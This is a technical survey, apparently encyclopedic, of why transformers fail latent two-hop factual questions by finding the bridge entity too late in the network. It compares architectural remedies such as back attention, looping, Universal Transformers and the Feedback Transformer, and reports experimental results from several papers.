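# Architectural remedies for language models that run out of layers in latent multi-hop reasoning

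## How a transformer answers a two-step question without writing anything down

In latent multi-hop reasoning, a language model answers a question that requires several facts in sequence without writing out the intermediate steps. The standard case is the two-hop question. To complete "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", a model needs one fact to get from Mozart to his mother, Maria Anna, and a second to get from her to her husband, Leopold. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, call the intermediate entity, here Maria Anna, the bridge entity.

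Models often fail two-step questions even when they answer each half correctly on its own. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence for one explanation, that the model works out the bridge entity too deep in the network for the remaining layers to look up the second fact. Researchers have since proposed several architectural changes to give the second step more layers of computation.

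### Layers, positions and hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies one position in the sequence. Simplifying a little, "Mozart's mother's spouse is" has six tokens: "Mozart", "'s", "mother", "'s", "spouse" and "is". For each position, the network keeps a vector called the hidden state, which can have from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The hidden state starts as the token's embedding, a vector learned in training, and then passes through a stack of layers. The models that Biran and colleagues examined have 32 to 80 layers.

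Each layer computes two things for each position and adds both to the existing state. With h_i^l for the state at position i after layer l, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, write the update as

h_i^l = h_i^(l-1) + A_i^l + F_i^l

where A is the output of the attention block and F the output of the feed-forward block. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Because layers add to the state and do not replace it, what one layer writes stays available to later ones unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running sum as a communication channel between layers.

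Attention moves information between positions, and it is the only part of the network that does. Position i computes a weight for each position p that it may read from, according to how well a query vector made from its own state matches a key vector made from the state at p. It then adds up transformed copies of those states in proportion to the weights:

A_i^l = sum over heads and positions p of α_(i,p) · W_o W_v h_p^(l-1)

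A head is one of several attention computations that run side by side, and the W matrices are learned. The superscript on the right means that layer l reads the other positions as layer l-1 left them. So if the state at "mother" first encodes Maria Anna at layer 22, no other position can read that before layer 23.

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares this to a memory in which the first matrix holds patterns to match against the state and the second holds what to add to the state when a pattern matches. Feed-forward blocks are therefore a natural place to store facts, but *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that attention heads often encode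 links between a subject and its attributes too. After the last layer, the model turns the state at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

A position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, enforces this causal mask by setting the scores of forbidden connections to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The state at "mother" therefore depends only on "Mozart's mother", and it is the same whether the text continues with "is" or "'s spouse is". The model cannot speed up the first lookup at that position to prepare for a second one. In "The spouse of the mother of Mozart is", both relations come before "Mozart", so the state at that name can depend on them. Yu and colleagues expect the possessive form to be harder for this reason.

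### From one lookup to two

Recalling even a single fact uses a large share of a transformer's layers. Geva and colleagues studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple", in a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and in the 28-layer GPT-J. They blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. From this and related interventions they inferred three steps. First, early feed-forward blocks add many facts about the subject to the state at the subject's last token. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then reaches the last position. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's state. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right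 answer by up to 60%.

A two-hop question needs this kind of retrieval twice. In the Mozart prompt, the first hop can take place at "mother", which can read from "Mozart". By some layer, the state at "mother" encodes Maria Anna, the bridge entity. The second hop takes place further right, at "spouse" or "is", where attention has to read the bridge entity from the "mother" position, combine it with the relation "spouse", and retrieve Leopold. The second lookup takes the output of the first as its input, so the two cannot run in parallel.

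A correct answer does not prove that a model took this route. Leopold is also Mozart's father, so a model might have associated the two names directly. Biran and colleagues tried to screen out such shortcuts by deleting part of the question. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" for any model that still answered "Yoko Ono" when they removed either the song title or the words "the performer of".

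### What writing the step down changes

With chain of thought, the model writes its intermediate steps as text before it answers, for example "Mozart's mother is Maria Anna. Her spouse is". *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that worked examples in the prompt are enough to make sufficiently large models do this. The model converts the final layer's output into a token, and that token's embedding enters layer 1 at a new position. The name "Maria Anna" then passes through every layer, including the ones that hold the fact about her husband.

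In a standard transformer, attention carries information to later tokens and higher layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the written text. This route carries little information, because one token replaces a vector of thousands of numbers, but a person can read the text.

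In theory, writing out intermediate steps greatly expands the range of problems a transformer can solve. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC0, a small class that very shallow circuits can handle, if it must answer immediately. If it can write T steps first, and its embedding size grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve.

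A transformer that writes nothing down is limited by its serial depth, the number of layer computations that must run one after another before it emits a token. A plain 30-layer model has a serial depth of 30. A longer prompt barely changes this, because all positions in a layer run in parallel. With chain of thought, the count restarts at each token the model writes.

### A thirty-layer example

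A hypothetical example shows how a model can run out of layers. Suppose a 30-layer model stores its facts about people in layers 10 to 20. A lookup works only if the hidden state identifies the person by the time it enters layer 10. Layers 10 to 20 then supply the stored facts about that person, and layers 21 and 22 select the requested one.

This works well for the prompt "Mozart's mother is". The answer is ready at layer 22, which leaves eight layers to turn it into an output.

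On "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the first lookup happens at the same layers as before, because the causal mask makes the state at "mother" identical. Maria Anna appears there at layer 22, and the last position can read her name at layer 23. But the fact that her husband is Leopold is stored in layers 10 to 20, which the computation has already passed. None of the eight remaining layers can do the lookup, so the model fails even though it has both facts.

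Training doesn't necessarily put a second copy of the facts in the later layers, a problem that *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls depth-local storage. If the training text states that Bob's wife is Carol but never uses that fact as the second step of a longer question, training puts little direct pressure on the model to store it in the later layers, where a second hop would need it. Real models are less tidy than the toy model. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that higher layers also hold some knowledge, so a late second lookup may be weak rather than impossible.

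### Three remedies on the same model

Suppose each of the 30 layers has 100 million weights, 3 billion in all.

Back attention, a remedy from Yu and colleagues, lets an early layer read hidden states from later ones. In the toy model, all 30 layers run first. In an added attention step, the last position then reads the "mother" position's state from layer 22 or above and adds the result to its own state from layer 9. Layers 10 to 30 then run again. Layer 10 now starts with Maria Anna present, so layers 10 to 20 can supply her husband, and Leopold is ready at layer 22 of the rerun. The serial depth is 30 + 21 = 51 layers, plus the added attention step. Yu and colleagues put the new weights at 0.002% of an 8-billion-weight model.

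In a looped transformer, the states that leave layer 30 at every position go back in at layer 1, and the same 30 layers run again. In the second loop, the "mother" position already carries Maria Anna, so the last position can read her name in layers 1 to 9, and layers 10 to 20 do the second lookup with the same stored facts as before. The serial depth is now 60, but the model still has 3 billion weights. Looping adds no knowledge, and Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) note in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* that looped and ordinary models with equal numbers of weights can memorize about equally much. However, layer 1, which receives only clean token embeddings in an ordinary model, must also work on the output of layer 30.

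The third remedy makes the stack taller by adding layers 31 to 50, with layers 31 to 41 holding their own copy of the facts in layers 10 to 20. The bridge entity is ready at layer 22, well before layer 31 uses it, and Leopold emerges at layer 43. The serial depth is 50, the lowest of the three, but the weights rise to 5 billion. The extra layers also don't help with a fact that training never stored in them, which is the depth-local storage problem again.

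Longer questions pull the designs further apart, since a three-hop question needs one more rerun, loop or copy of the facts:

| Design | Serial depth, two hops | Weights, two hops | Serial depth, three hops | Weights, three hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back attention | 51, plus 1 attention step | 3 billion, plus a small addition | 72, plus 2 attention steps | 3 billion, plus a small addition |
| Looping | 60 | 3 billion | 90 | 3 billion |
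| Added layers | 50 | 5 billion | 70 | 7 billion |

If a remedy increases both a model's depth and its number of weights, either could explain its gains. Experiments can separate the two with matched controls, which are comparison models with the same depth or the same number of weights. Massoli and colleagues, for instance, looped an 11-layer block four or eight times and compared it with ordinary models of 44 or 88 separate layers. At the same width, an ordinary model has the same serial depth as its looped counterpart but roughly four or eight times the layer weights. They therefore also trained narrower ordinary models, which had a smaller hidden state but about as many weights as the looped model.

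### Why layers are a rough unit

Counting layers is good enough for the toy example, but what counts as one layer is partly a convention. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask, for example, whether a normalization step is its own layer. They instead measure circuit depth, which is the longest chain of elementary operations, each on at most two numbers, in the shallowest equivalent circuit of reasonable size. Adding n numbers takes about log2 n steps, because the additions can run in pairs. Their opaque serial depth counts only the computation between points that a person can interpret, such as the tokens of a chain of thought.

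The absolute figures depend on which elementary operations one allows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate at most 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow more powerful operations and get 1,954 for the same model. Ratios hold up better. For a standard transformer with L layers, hidden states of d numbers and a sequence of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

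depth ≈ L · (4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17)

With d = 4,096 and S = 32,768, each layer adds 48 + 15 + 17 = 80 to the depth. The toy model then has a depth of 2,400, the looped version 4,800 and the 50-layer version 4,000, in the same proportions as 30, 60 and 50.

A model's circuit depth can still be out of proportion to its layer count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, each of which runs two long iterative normalizations, and these add about 12,200 to the model's circuit depth in total. Sheffield and colleagues regard that as a flaw in their measure of depth, since each normalization takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights.

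## 2018 to 2023: early designs that feed later states back or reuse layers

Researchers proposed looping layers and reading later states before anyone found that models run out of layers in latent multi-hop reasoning. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, reused one layer many times so that a transformer could handle inputs longer than any in its training data. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, let every layer read states from the top of the network so that a model could track a situation that changes from token to token. Neither group set out to chain facts stored in a model's weights, the task on which Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that the second step happens late in the network.

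### Universal Transformers

Recurrent networks, the standard choice for language before transformers, apply the same weights to each token in turn. This makes them slow to train, because the tokens cannot be processed in parallel, but it suits tasks that repeat one operation many times. Ordinary transformers often fail such tasks, even copying a string, once the input is longer than those in training. Dehghani and colleagues kept the repetition but applied it across depth, using the same layer repeatedly to update all positions in parallel.

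Write H^t for the hidden states of all positions after step t. One step computes

A^t = LayerNorm(H^(t-1) + P^t + SelfAttention(H^(t-1) + P^t))

H^t = LayerNorm(A^t + Transition(A^t))

LayerNorm rescales the numbers, and Transition is a feed-forward block or a convolution, depending on the task. The learned weights inside SelfAttention and Transition have no index t because they are the same at every step. The step embedding P^t does change, so the shared layer can behave differently on its fifth pass than on its first. For position i and even-numbered dimension 2j of a d-dimensional state, it is

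P^t(i, 2j) = sin(i / 10000^(2j/d)) + sin(t / 10000^(2j/d))

with cosines in the odd dimensions. The first term marks the position and the second marks the step.

A transformer that applies one shared layer for a fixed number of steps is an ordinary transformer whose layers all have the same weights. But the number of steps can also grow with the input, even after training. Some functions have to process their input elements one after another. On such a function, any stack of T layers gets some input with more than T elements wrong, but a shared layer can run for more steps when the input is longer.

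Dehghani and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary transformer on a wide range of tasks:

| Task | Measure | Ordinary transformer | Universal Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI question answering, 10,000 training examples | Error | 15.2% | 0.21% |
| Copying digits, trained on length 40, tested on 400 | Whole sequences correct | 3% | 35% |
| Reversing digits, same lengths | Whole sequences correct | 6% | 46% |
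| Addition, same lengths | Whole sequences correct | 0% | 2% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | Accuracy | 0% | 19% |
| English-German translation | BLEU (higher is better) | 28.0 | 28.9 |

The bAbI result is the closest to two-hop questions. In one bAbI story, Mary went to the bathroom, took the apple there and dropped it, and the model has to combine two of the sentences to answer where the apple is. Dehghani and colleagues saw attention settle on the relevant sentences over successive steps, and already described this as a kind of multi-hop reasoning. However, the facts are in the prompt, so the model never has to recall one from its weights, and it can still use the second fact if it finds the bridge entity in a late layer. The bAbI figures are also from the best of ten runs, chosen on validation data, but the Universal Transformer's average error over all ten was 0.73%,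 still far below the ordinary transformer's best.

The translation comparison controls for the number of weights, which is usually hard to do when layers are shared. If the 30-layer toy model used one layer 30 times, it would have 100 million weights instead of 3 billion, and making that layer wide enough to restore the original number would require much more computation at every step. In *MoEUT*, Csordás, Irie and colleagues (2024) blame this problem for the poor performance of shared-layer transformers in language modeling, where the number of weights matters a lot. Their model has a larger pool of weights, of which each token uses only some, and it was the first shared-layer transformer to slightly outperform ordinary transformers on language modeling tasks. Large pretrained language models such as Huginn and Ouro have since reused layers too.

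### Adaptive halting

Some tokens need more processing than others, so Dehghani and colleagues also tried letting each position stop separately. They took the mechanism from Alex Graves's *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). After each step, a small learned unit turns the position's state into a halting probability. The position stops once the sum of its probabilities exceeds a threshold, and the model copies its state forward unchanged while other positions continue.

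Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and a position produces the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 at successive steps. The total passes the threshold at the third step, so the number of steps N is 3. The third step's weight is the remainder R, which is 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6. In Graves's version, the output is the average of the three states with weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Without a penalty for extra steps, the network would run for as long as possible, so training adds one proportional to N + R, which is 3.6 here.

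On bAbI, the halting model averaged 2.3 steps per position on tasks that need one supporting fact, 3.1 on those that need two and 3.8 on those that need three. On LAMBADA it averaged 8.2 steps, so Dehghani and colleagues also trained models with a fixed 8 or 9 steps to see whether the extra depth alone explained the gain. Both fixed-step models beat the 6-step model but not the halting one. On translation, halting made results slightly worse.

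Later researchers often left halting out. *PonderNet* (2021) describes the original mechanism as sensitive to the size of the penalty, and notes that the penalty's gradient is biased because it passes only through the last step. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, found another problem in the initial halting setting. Graves recommended a setting that makes early halting likely, to avoid very long runs. With it, a position initially stops after one or two steps, and with the common default, after about two. Sapunov trained a small Universal Transformer with the default on very hard Sudoku puzzles, giving it 16 extra learned vectors as scratch space. The model solved about 50% of the puzzles with two random seeds, but with a third it solved 3.6% and never learned to use more depth. When Sapunov started the model at nearly full depth, it solved 56.6% with the third seed.

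Halting can also fail on questions that need more steps than those in training. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a Universal Transformer with halting had to judge whether one node of a graph can be reached from another. On paths longer than those in training, its number of steps barely grew with length, and from 8 hops on its accuracy was no better than chance. Step counts did rise on bAbI, but there the model had trained on all the question types.

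### The Feedback Transformer

Fan and colleagues started from an odd feature of text generation. By the time a model works on the next token, it has already run every earlier token through all of its layers. Yet layer 5 at the new position can read only what layer 4 produced at the earlier ones. They replaced the states that attention reads with one memory vector per past position:

m_t = sum over layers l = 0 to L of Softmax(w^l) · x_t^l

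Here x_t^l is the state at position t after layer l, with l = 0 for the token embedding, and w^l is one learned number per layer. The softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Every layer at a later position then attends to the same memory vectors:

z_t^l = Attn(x_t^l, {m_(t-τ), ..., m_(t-1)})

where τ is how far back the model can look. The first layer can thus read what the last layer worked out about an earlier token. The only new parameters are the numbers w^l.

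This design would let the toy model from the previous section answer the two-hop question. The "mother" position runs through all 30 layers, and its memory vector includes Maria Anna from layer 22 onward. The last position can read her name in layer 1, in time for layers 10 to 20 to supply her husband. However, each position must wait for the one before it to finish, so the six-token prompt has a serial depth of 6 × 30 = 180 layers, and this depth grows with prompt length. The design gains depth only from position to position, so it doesn't help a model that has to do several lookups at the last token.

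The tests were about tracking a changing state. In one, the model read 100 random moves on a small grid and had to report the position after each move. An ordinary transformer reached 68% accuracy and the Feedback Transformer 100%. In another, the model ran short programs that assign, increase and compare variables. Fan and colleagues also tried adding layers here:

| Model | Accuracy, 3 variables | Accuracy, 5 variables |
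|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 4 layers | 33.7% | 37.5% |
| Ordinary transformer, 8 layers | 47.4% | 29.1% |
| Feedback Transformer | 99.1% | 92.6% |

The gains on ordinary text were smaller. On WikiText-103, a language modeling benchmark drawn from Wikipedia, a Feedback Transformer with 126 million weights reached a perplexity of 18.3, compared with 19.9 for an ordinary transformer with 140 million. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the correct next words higher probability. An ablation on a smaller dataset supports the idea that access to later layers helps. When every layer could read only the output of the first layer, the model did no better than an ordinary transformer, and memories built from higher layers worked better.

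The Feedback Transformer is slower to train than an ordinary transformer, which can train on all positions of a text at once because each layer needs only the output of the layer below. The Feedback Transformer has to process the text token by token, and on WikiText-103 it took 3.5 days to train instead of 1.2. Both models generate text token by token, and the Feedback Transformer did so faster, at 2,176 words per second against 592, largely because all its layers share one set of keys and values.

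Later designs tried to keep the feedback and avoid some of its drawbacks. *TransformerFAM* (2024) feeds states back between intermediate layers, on the hypothesis that the top layers are too specialized in producing output. *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026), by Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, lets each layer read its own outputs at earlier positions and organizes training so that much less data moves in and out of memory. Its 6-layer model had a lower loss than an ordinary 24-layer one with the same 300 million weights. But a layer that reads only its own outputs still can't read later layers. In the toy model, the last position could read Maria Anna at layer 22 instead of 23, which is still too late for layers 10 to 20 to use. Back attention (2025) does let an early layer read later ones.

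### Looped transformers as programmable computers

Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, asked what a looped transformer can compute in principle. They define one as follows:

for i = 1 to T: X ← TF(W; X)

X holds a vector for every position, TF is a stack of transformer layers, and W is the stack's weights, which stay the same in every loop. A Universal Transformer with a fixed number of steps is the case where the stack has one layer and a step embedding is added.

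The proof gives explicit weights that make such a model run any program written with a single instruction, SUBLEQ(a, b, c). The instruction subtracts the number at memory address a from the number at address b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to instruction c. Otherwise it continues to the next instruction. For example, if address a holds 3 and address b holds 5, the first run stores 2 at b and the program continues. A second run stores -1 at b and the program jumps to c. Given unlimited memory, this instruction is enough to express any computer program.

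The program and its data sit in the model's input, next to scratch space. Each loop executes one instruction in nine layers, however long the program is. The first layer copies the current instruction into the scratch space, and the next fetches the two numbers at the addresses in that instruction. Further layers subtract, write the result back, choose the next instruction and correct rounding errors. A 13-layer version can invert matrices or train a small neural network by gradient descent.

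Fetching an instruction and then the data it points to is a two-step lookup, and the construction does the second step one layer after the first. But here too, everything the model looks up is in its input.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Giannou and colleagues chose the weights by hand, and they warn that their constructions share "no similarities with how real-world language models are trained". Training starts from random weights and makes small changes that reduce the error on examples, so it can settle on poor weights even when much better ones exist. Sapunov trained a Sudoku model three times with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. Two runs succeeded, so good weights also existed for the one that failed. Language models are also trained to predict text, which they can often do by memorizing an answer instead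 of computing it in steps.

Some researchers went on to train looped models. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) developed a training method for problems such as fitting a line to data points in the prompt, and the trained models could keep improving their solutions when run for more loops than in training. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, proved that for linear regression, the best weights make each loop carry out one step of gradient descent, and that training converges toward those weights. The proof of convergence covers linear attention without feed-forward blocks, on normally distributed data, so we can infer little from it about models that have to store facts. Others kept setting the weights by hand, and *Loom* (2026) extends the construction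 from one instruction to 22.

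## 2024: evidence that the second step starts too late

In 2024, two groups found evidence that transformers struggle with two-hop questions because the second step starts too late in the network. Biran and colleagues recorded the layers at which the bridge entity and the answer first appear in pretrained language models. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues trained small models from scratch so they could control which facts a model saw as a second step.

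### Where the bridge entity and the answer appear

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six models on them. For each model, they removed the questions it could answer with part of the prompt missing, which left 70,334 to 74,056. This filter probably doesn't catch every shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) warns that a model can answer correctly because the subject or the relation often appears near the answer in its training data, and some of these associations may work only with the full prompt.

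From the remaining questions they sampled two groups for each model. The successes, 172 to 656 per model, were questions the model answered correctly and whose first hop it also got right when asked it separately. The failures, 202 to 595 per model, were questions it got wrong although it answered both hops correctly when asked them separately.

They used Patchscopes to find out which entity a hidden state encodes. They copied the state into a second run of the same model, where it replaced a placeholder at the end of a prompt that lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung with a short description of each. The model then continued the text. If it wrote about John Lennon, they took the original state to encode John Lennon. They did this for every layer at two positions, the end of the first entity's name ("Imagine") and the end of the original prompt.

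| Model | Layers | Bridge first appears (successes / failures) | Answer first appears (successes / failures) | Answer found at last position (successes / failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 | 73% / 47% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 | 71% / 33% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 | 74% / 40% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 | 86% / 50% |
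| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 | 80% / 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 | 77% / 52% |

The layer figures average only the cases in which the method found the entity, which for the bridge entity was 41% to 78% of cases. In every model, the bridge entity appears before the answer. Biran and colleagues also found signs of information moving from the first position to the last in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers. These results fit a process in which the model first finds John Lennon and then uses him to find Yoko Ono.

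The evidence that failures come from a late first hop is weaker. The bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the six models, by three layers in LLaMA 3 8B but by only 0.2 in LLaMA 2 7B. In the other two it appeared slightly earlier. The averages also leave plenty of layers for the second hop. In LLaMA 2 7B, for example, the bridge entity appears around layer 9 of 32 even in failures. So if these models run out of layers, they run out of layers that hold the right facts, which is how Biran and colleagues interpret their results.

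In a third to two-thirds of the failures (last column of the table), the correct answer could be read out at the last position even though the model gave a different one. Yu and colleagues later proposed a rival explanation, that the bridge entity outcompetes the answer. The decoding method may also explain some of these cases, because a copied state passes through more layers in the second run, which could finish a lookup that the original run had only begun.

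### Back-patching

If early layers hold the facts that a late second hop needs, sending a late hidden state back to those layers should repair some failures. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They ran a prompt and saved the hidden state at one position after a later layer. They then ran the prompt again, replacing the state at an earlier layer with the saved one and letting the rest of the run continue as usual. Back-patching doesn't change the model's weights or require knowing the bridge entity.

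Back-patching repaired 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and position. At the last position, it worked best when it copied the saved state from the upper layers into the lower ones, as one would expect if the lower layers hold facts that the upper ones lack.

However, a failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so each question had up to 496 chances, and someone who didn't already know the answer could not tell which pair to trust. The 66% is therefore an upper bound on what a perfect choice of layers could achieve. Questions the model already answered correctly stayed at 100% because only one pair had to leave the answer intact.

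Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not a practical way to run a model, and that chain of thought would be far more effective if the goal is only to get correct answers. A fixed choice of layers may recover very little. In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) used a preset rule to move only the attention queries from later to earlier layers. This gained 1.7 percentage points in one model without loops and at most 8.9 in another.

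### Larger models and longer chains

Larger pretrained models are better at the first hop, but apparently not at the second. Yang and colleagues measured the two separately in LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, on 45,595 prompts of 52 types. For the first hop, they changed a prompt such as "The mother of the singer of 'Thriller' is" so that it mentioned "Superstition", a Stevie Wonder song, and checked whether the hidden state at the end of the song's title moved toward "Stevie". For the second hop, they adjusted that state to encode Stevie Wonder more strongly and checked whether the model's output became more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

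By chance, each change would go the right way half the time. The table gives the figure for the best layer.

| LLaMA 2 model | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 71% | 64% |
| 13B | 72% | 65% |
| 70B | 78% | 61% |

The 70B model has 80 layers and the 7B model has 32, but the extra depth and ten times the weights did not improve this measure of the second hop. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could be why larger models are no better at combining facts that they can recall separately. However, their measure records only the direction of a change, and a model can move toward the right answer without reaching it. The results also varied a lot by type of question. For prompts about the president of the country with a given anthem, the second-hop figure was between 82% and 89% in all three models.

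The evidence that models resolve hops in order is strongest for two-hop questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. On two-hop questions, they also found the bridge entity before the answer. But on the 275 four-hop questions that LLaMA 3 8B got right, the answer appeared at the last position around layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity appeared at the subject's position around layer 5.6. They conclude that early layers can recall a likely answer directly, without first resolving the intermediate hops.

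### Models trained from scratch

Nobody knows exactly which facts appeared as the second step of a longer statement in a pretrained model's training data. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 random relations to other entities, which makes 40,000 facts. A single fact is a sequence of three tokens: an entity, a relation and the answer. A two-hop example has four tokens: an entity, two relations and the answer, with the bridge entity left out.

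The training data contained all 40,000 facts individually, but the two-hop examples combined only a randomly chosen 38,000 (95%) of them. New combinations of these 38,000 facts test in-distribution composition. Combinations of the other 2,000, which the model saw only as single facts, test out-of-distribution composition.

In the main experiment, an 8-layer transformer trained on 7.2 two-hop examples for every in-distribution fact. It learned the training data almost perfectly within about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on new in-distribution questions had not exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training, and after about 50 times as many steps it answered nearly all of them, a delayed improvement called grokking. The model showed no sign of success on out-of-distribution questions even after 2 million steps, and using larger models or larger datasets did not change this.

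The recipe may be hard to reproduce with real text. Grokking came faster with more two-hop examples per fact, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, cite an estimate of only about 0.5 per fact for one benchmark of real-world questions.

Wang and colleagues then traced how the trained model computes its answers. They translated hidden states into the nearest tokens and swapped in states from other prompts to see which ones changed the answer. By layer 5, the state at the first relation encodes the bridge entity, and the state at the second relation still encodes that relation. Layers 6 to 8 combine the two and produce the answer. Before grokking, the state encoding the bridge entity had little influence on the output, which suggests the model had memorized its two-hop examples.

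The model may change its method because the two-stage method stores fewer items. Memorizing the training data means storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, 313,600 items in all. The two-stage method stores the 40,000 facts in the lower layers and at most one more copy in the upper layers, for a maximum of 80,000. Training also penalizes large weights, which in the long run favors the method that stores less. When Wang and colleagues increased the penalty, grokking came sooner.

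### Why some second steps fail

The out-of-distribution failure is a case of depth-local storage. Because 2,000 facts never occur as a second hop, training does not push the model to copy them into its upper layers. On out-of-distribution questions, Wang and colleagues still found the correct bridge entity at layer 5, so the first lookup had worked, but the upper layers did not contain the fact needed for the second.

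A second task supports this. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of model to compare an attribute, such as age, of two entities. This also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the model does both in its lower layers and compares the results in the layers above. It succeeded out of distribution too. The model could use facts it had seen only on their own, as long as it didn't need them late in the network.

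Zhang and colleagues repeated the two-hop experiment and tested each hop separately. Their ordinary 8-layer model reached over 80% accuracy when only the first fact was out of distribution, but stayed near zero whenever the second was. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, found that smaller models failed when either hop was missing from the two-hop training examples.

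Zhang and colleagues explain why practice on single facts does not prepare the upper layers. When the model answers a single fact, its lower layers have already found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn that state into an output. In two experiments on trained models, they checked this:

- For single facts, a linear function of the state at layer 5 predicts the state after the last layer almost perfectly. For two-hop questions it does so much less well.
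- When they stopped layers 6 to 8 from reading the entity's position, accuracy on single facts fell only slightly. When they stopped these layers from reading the bridge entity's position in two-hop questions, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

They then took a finished model and trained layers 6 to 8 directly on the missing facts, using as input the layer 5 hidden states that represent an entity and a relation. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had failed, even though this training included no new two-hop examples. The upper layers could therefore do the lookup, but the original training had never taught them the facts in a usable form.

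### The cost of storing facts for every step

Each hop of a k-hop question needs the result of the one before, so the hops take place in successive groups of layers. If any of n facts can come up at any hop and the groups have separate weights, each of the k groups needs all n facts, because it can use only the facts stored in its own weights or in states passed up from below. The model then stores up to k × n facts. If the groups share weights, as the loops of a looped transformer do, every hop uses the same copy and n facts are enough.

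In practice, a model can need fewer than k × n copies. A birth date can only be the last step of a chain, so the model doesn't need a copy of it for earlier steps. A model can also leave out copies that its training never requires, but it will then fail on questions that need them.

Johnston and colleagues put this into bits. With N people and R relations there are N × R facts, and each takes log2 N bits, enough to pick one person out of N. Memorizing the answer to every k-hop question takes N × R^k × log2 N bits. For 1,000 people and 17 relations, one fact takes about 10 bits, which gives:

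| Method | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Memorize every answer | 2.9 million bits | 49 million bits |
| Separate copy for each hop | 340,000 bits | 510,000 bits |
| One shared copy | 170,000 bits | 170,000 bits |

Transformers can memorize about 2 bits per weight, according to earlier research that Johnston and colleagues build on. At that rate, memorizing the information in the two-hop column takes 1.4 million, 170,000 and 85,000 weights.

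To see which method real transformers use, Johnston and colleagues trained 4-layer models of 250,000 to 15 million weights on made-up profiles of 1,000 to 250,000 people. They estimated how many bits each model had learned under each of the three assumptions. For models that answered directly, assuming two copies gave estimates closest to 2 bits per weight. For models that wrote out the bridge entity first, assuming one copy fit, as expected if the written name passes through the same layers again.

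This evidence is indirect. It assumes a 2-bit capacity, but Johnston and colleagues' own models reached only about 1.6 bits on single facts. Twelve-layer models gave less consistent results. The researchers also trained classifiers to read the bridge entity from the hidden states, but it was no easier to find in models that seemed to combine facts than in models that seemed to memorize.

### What sharing layers gains

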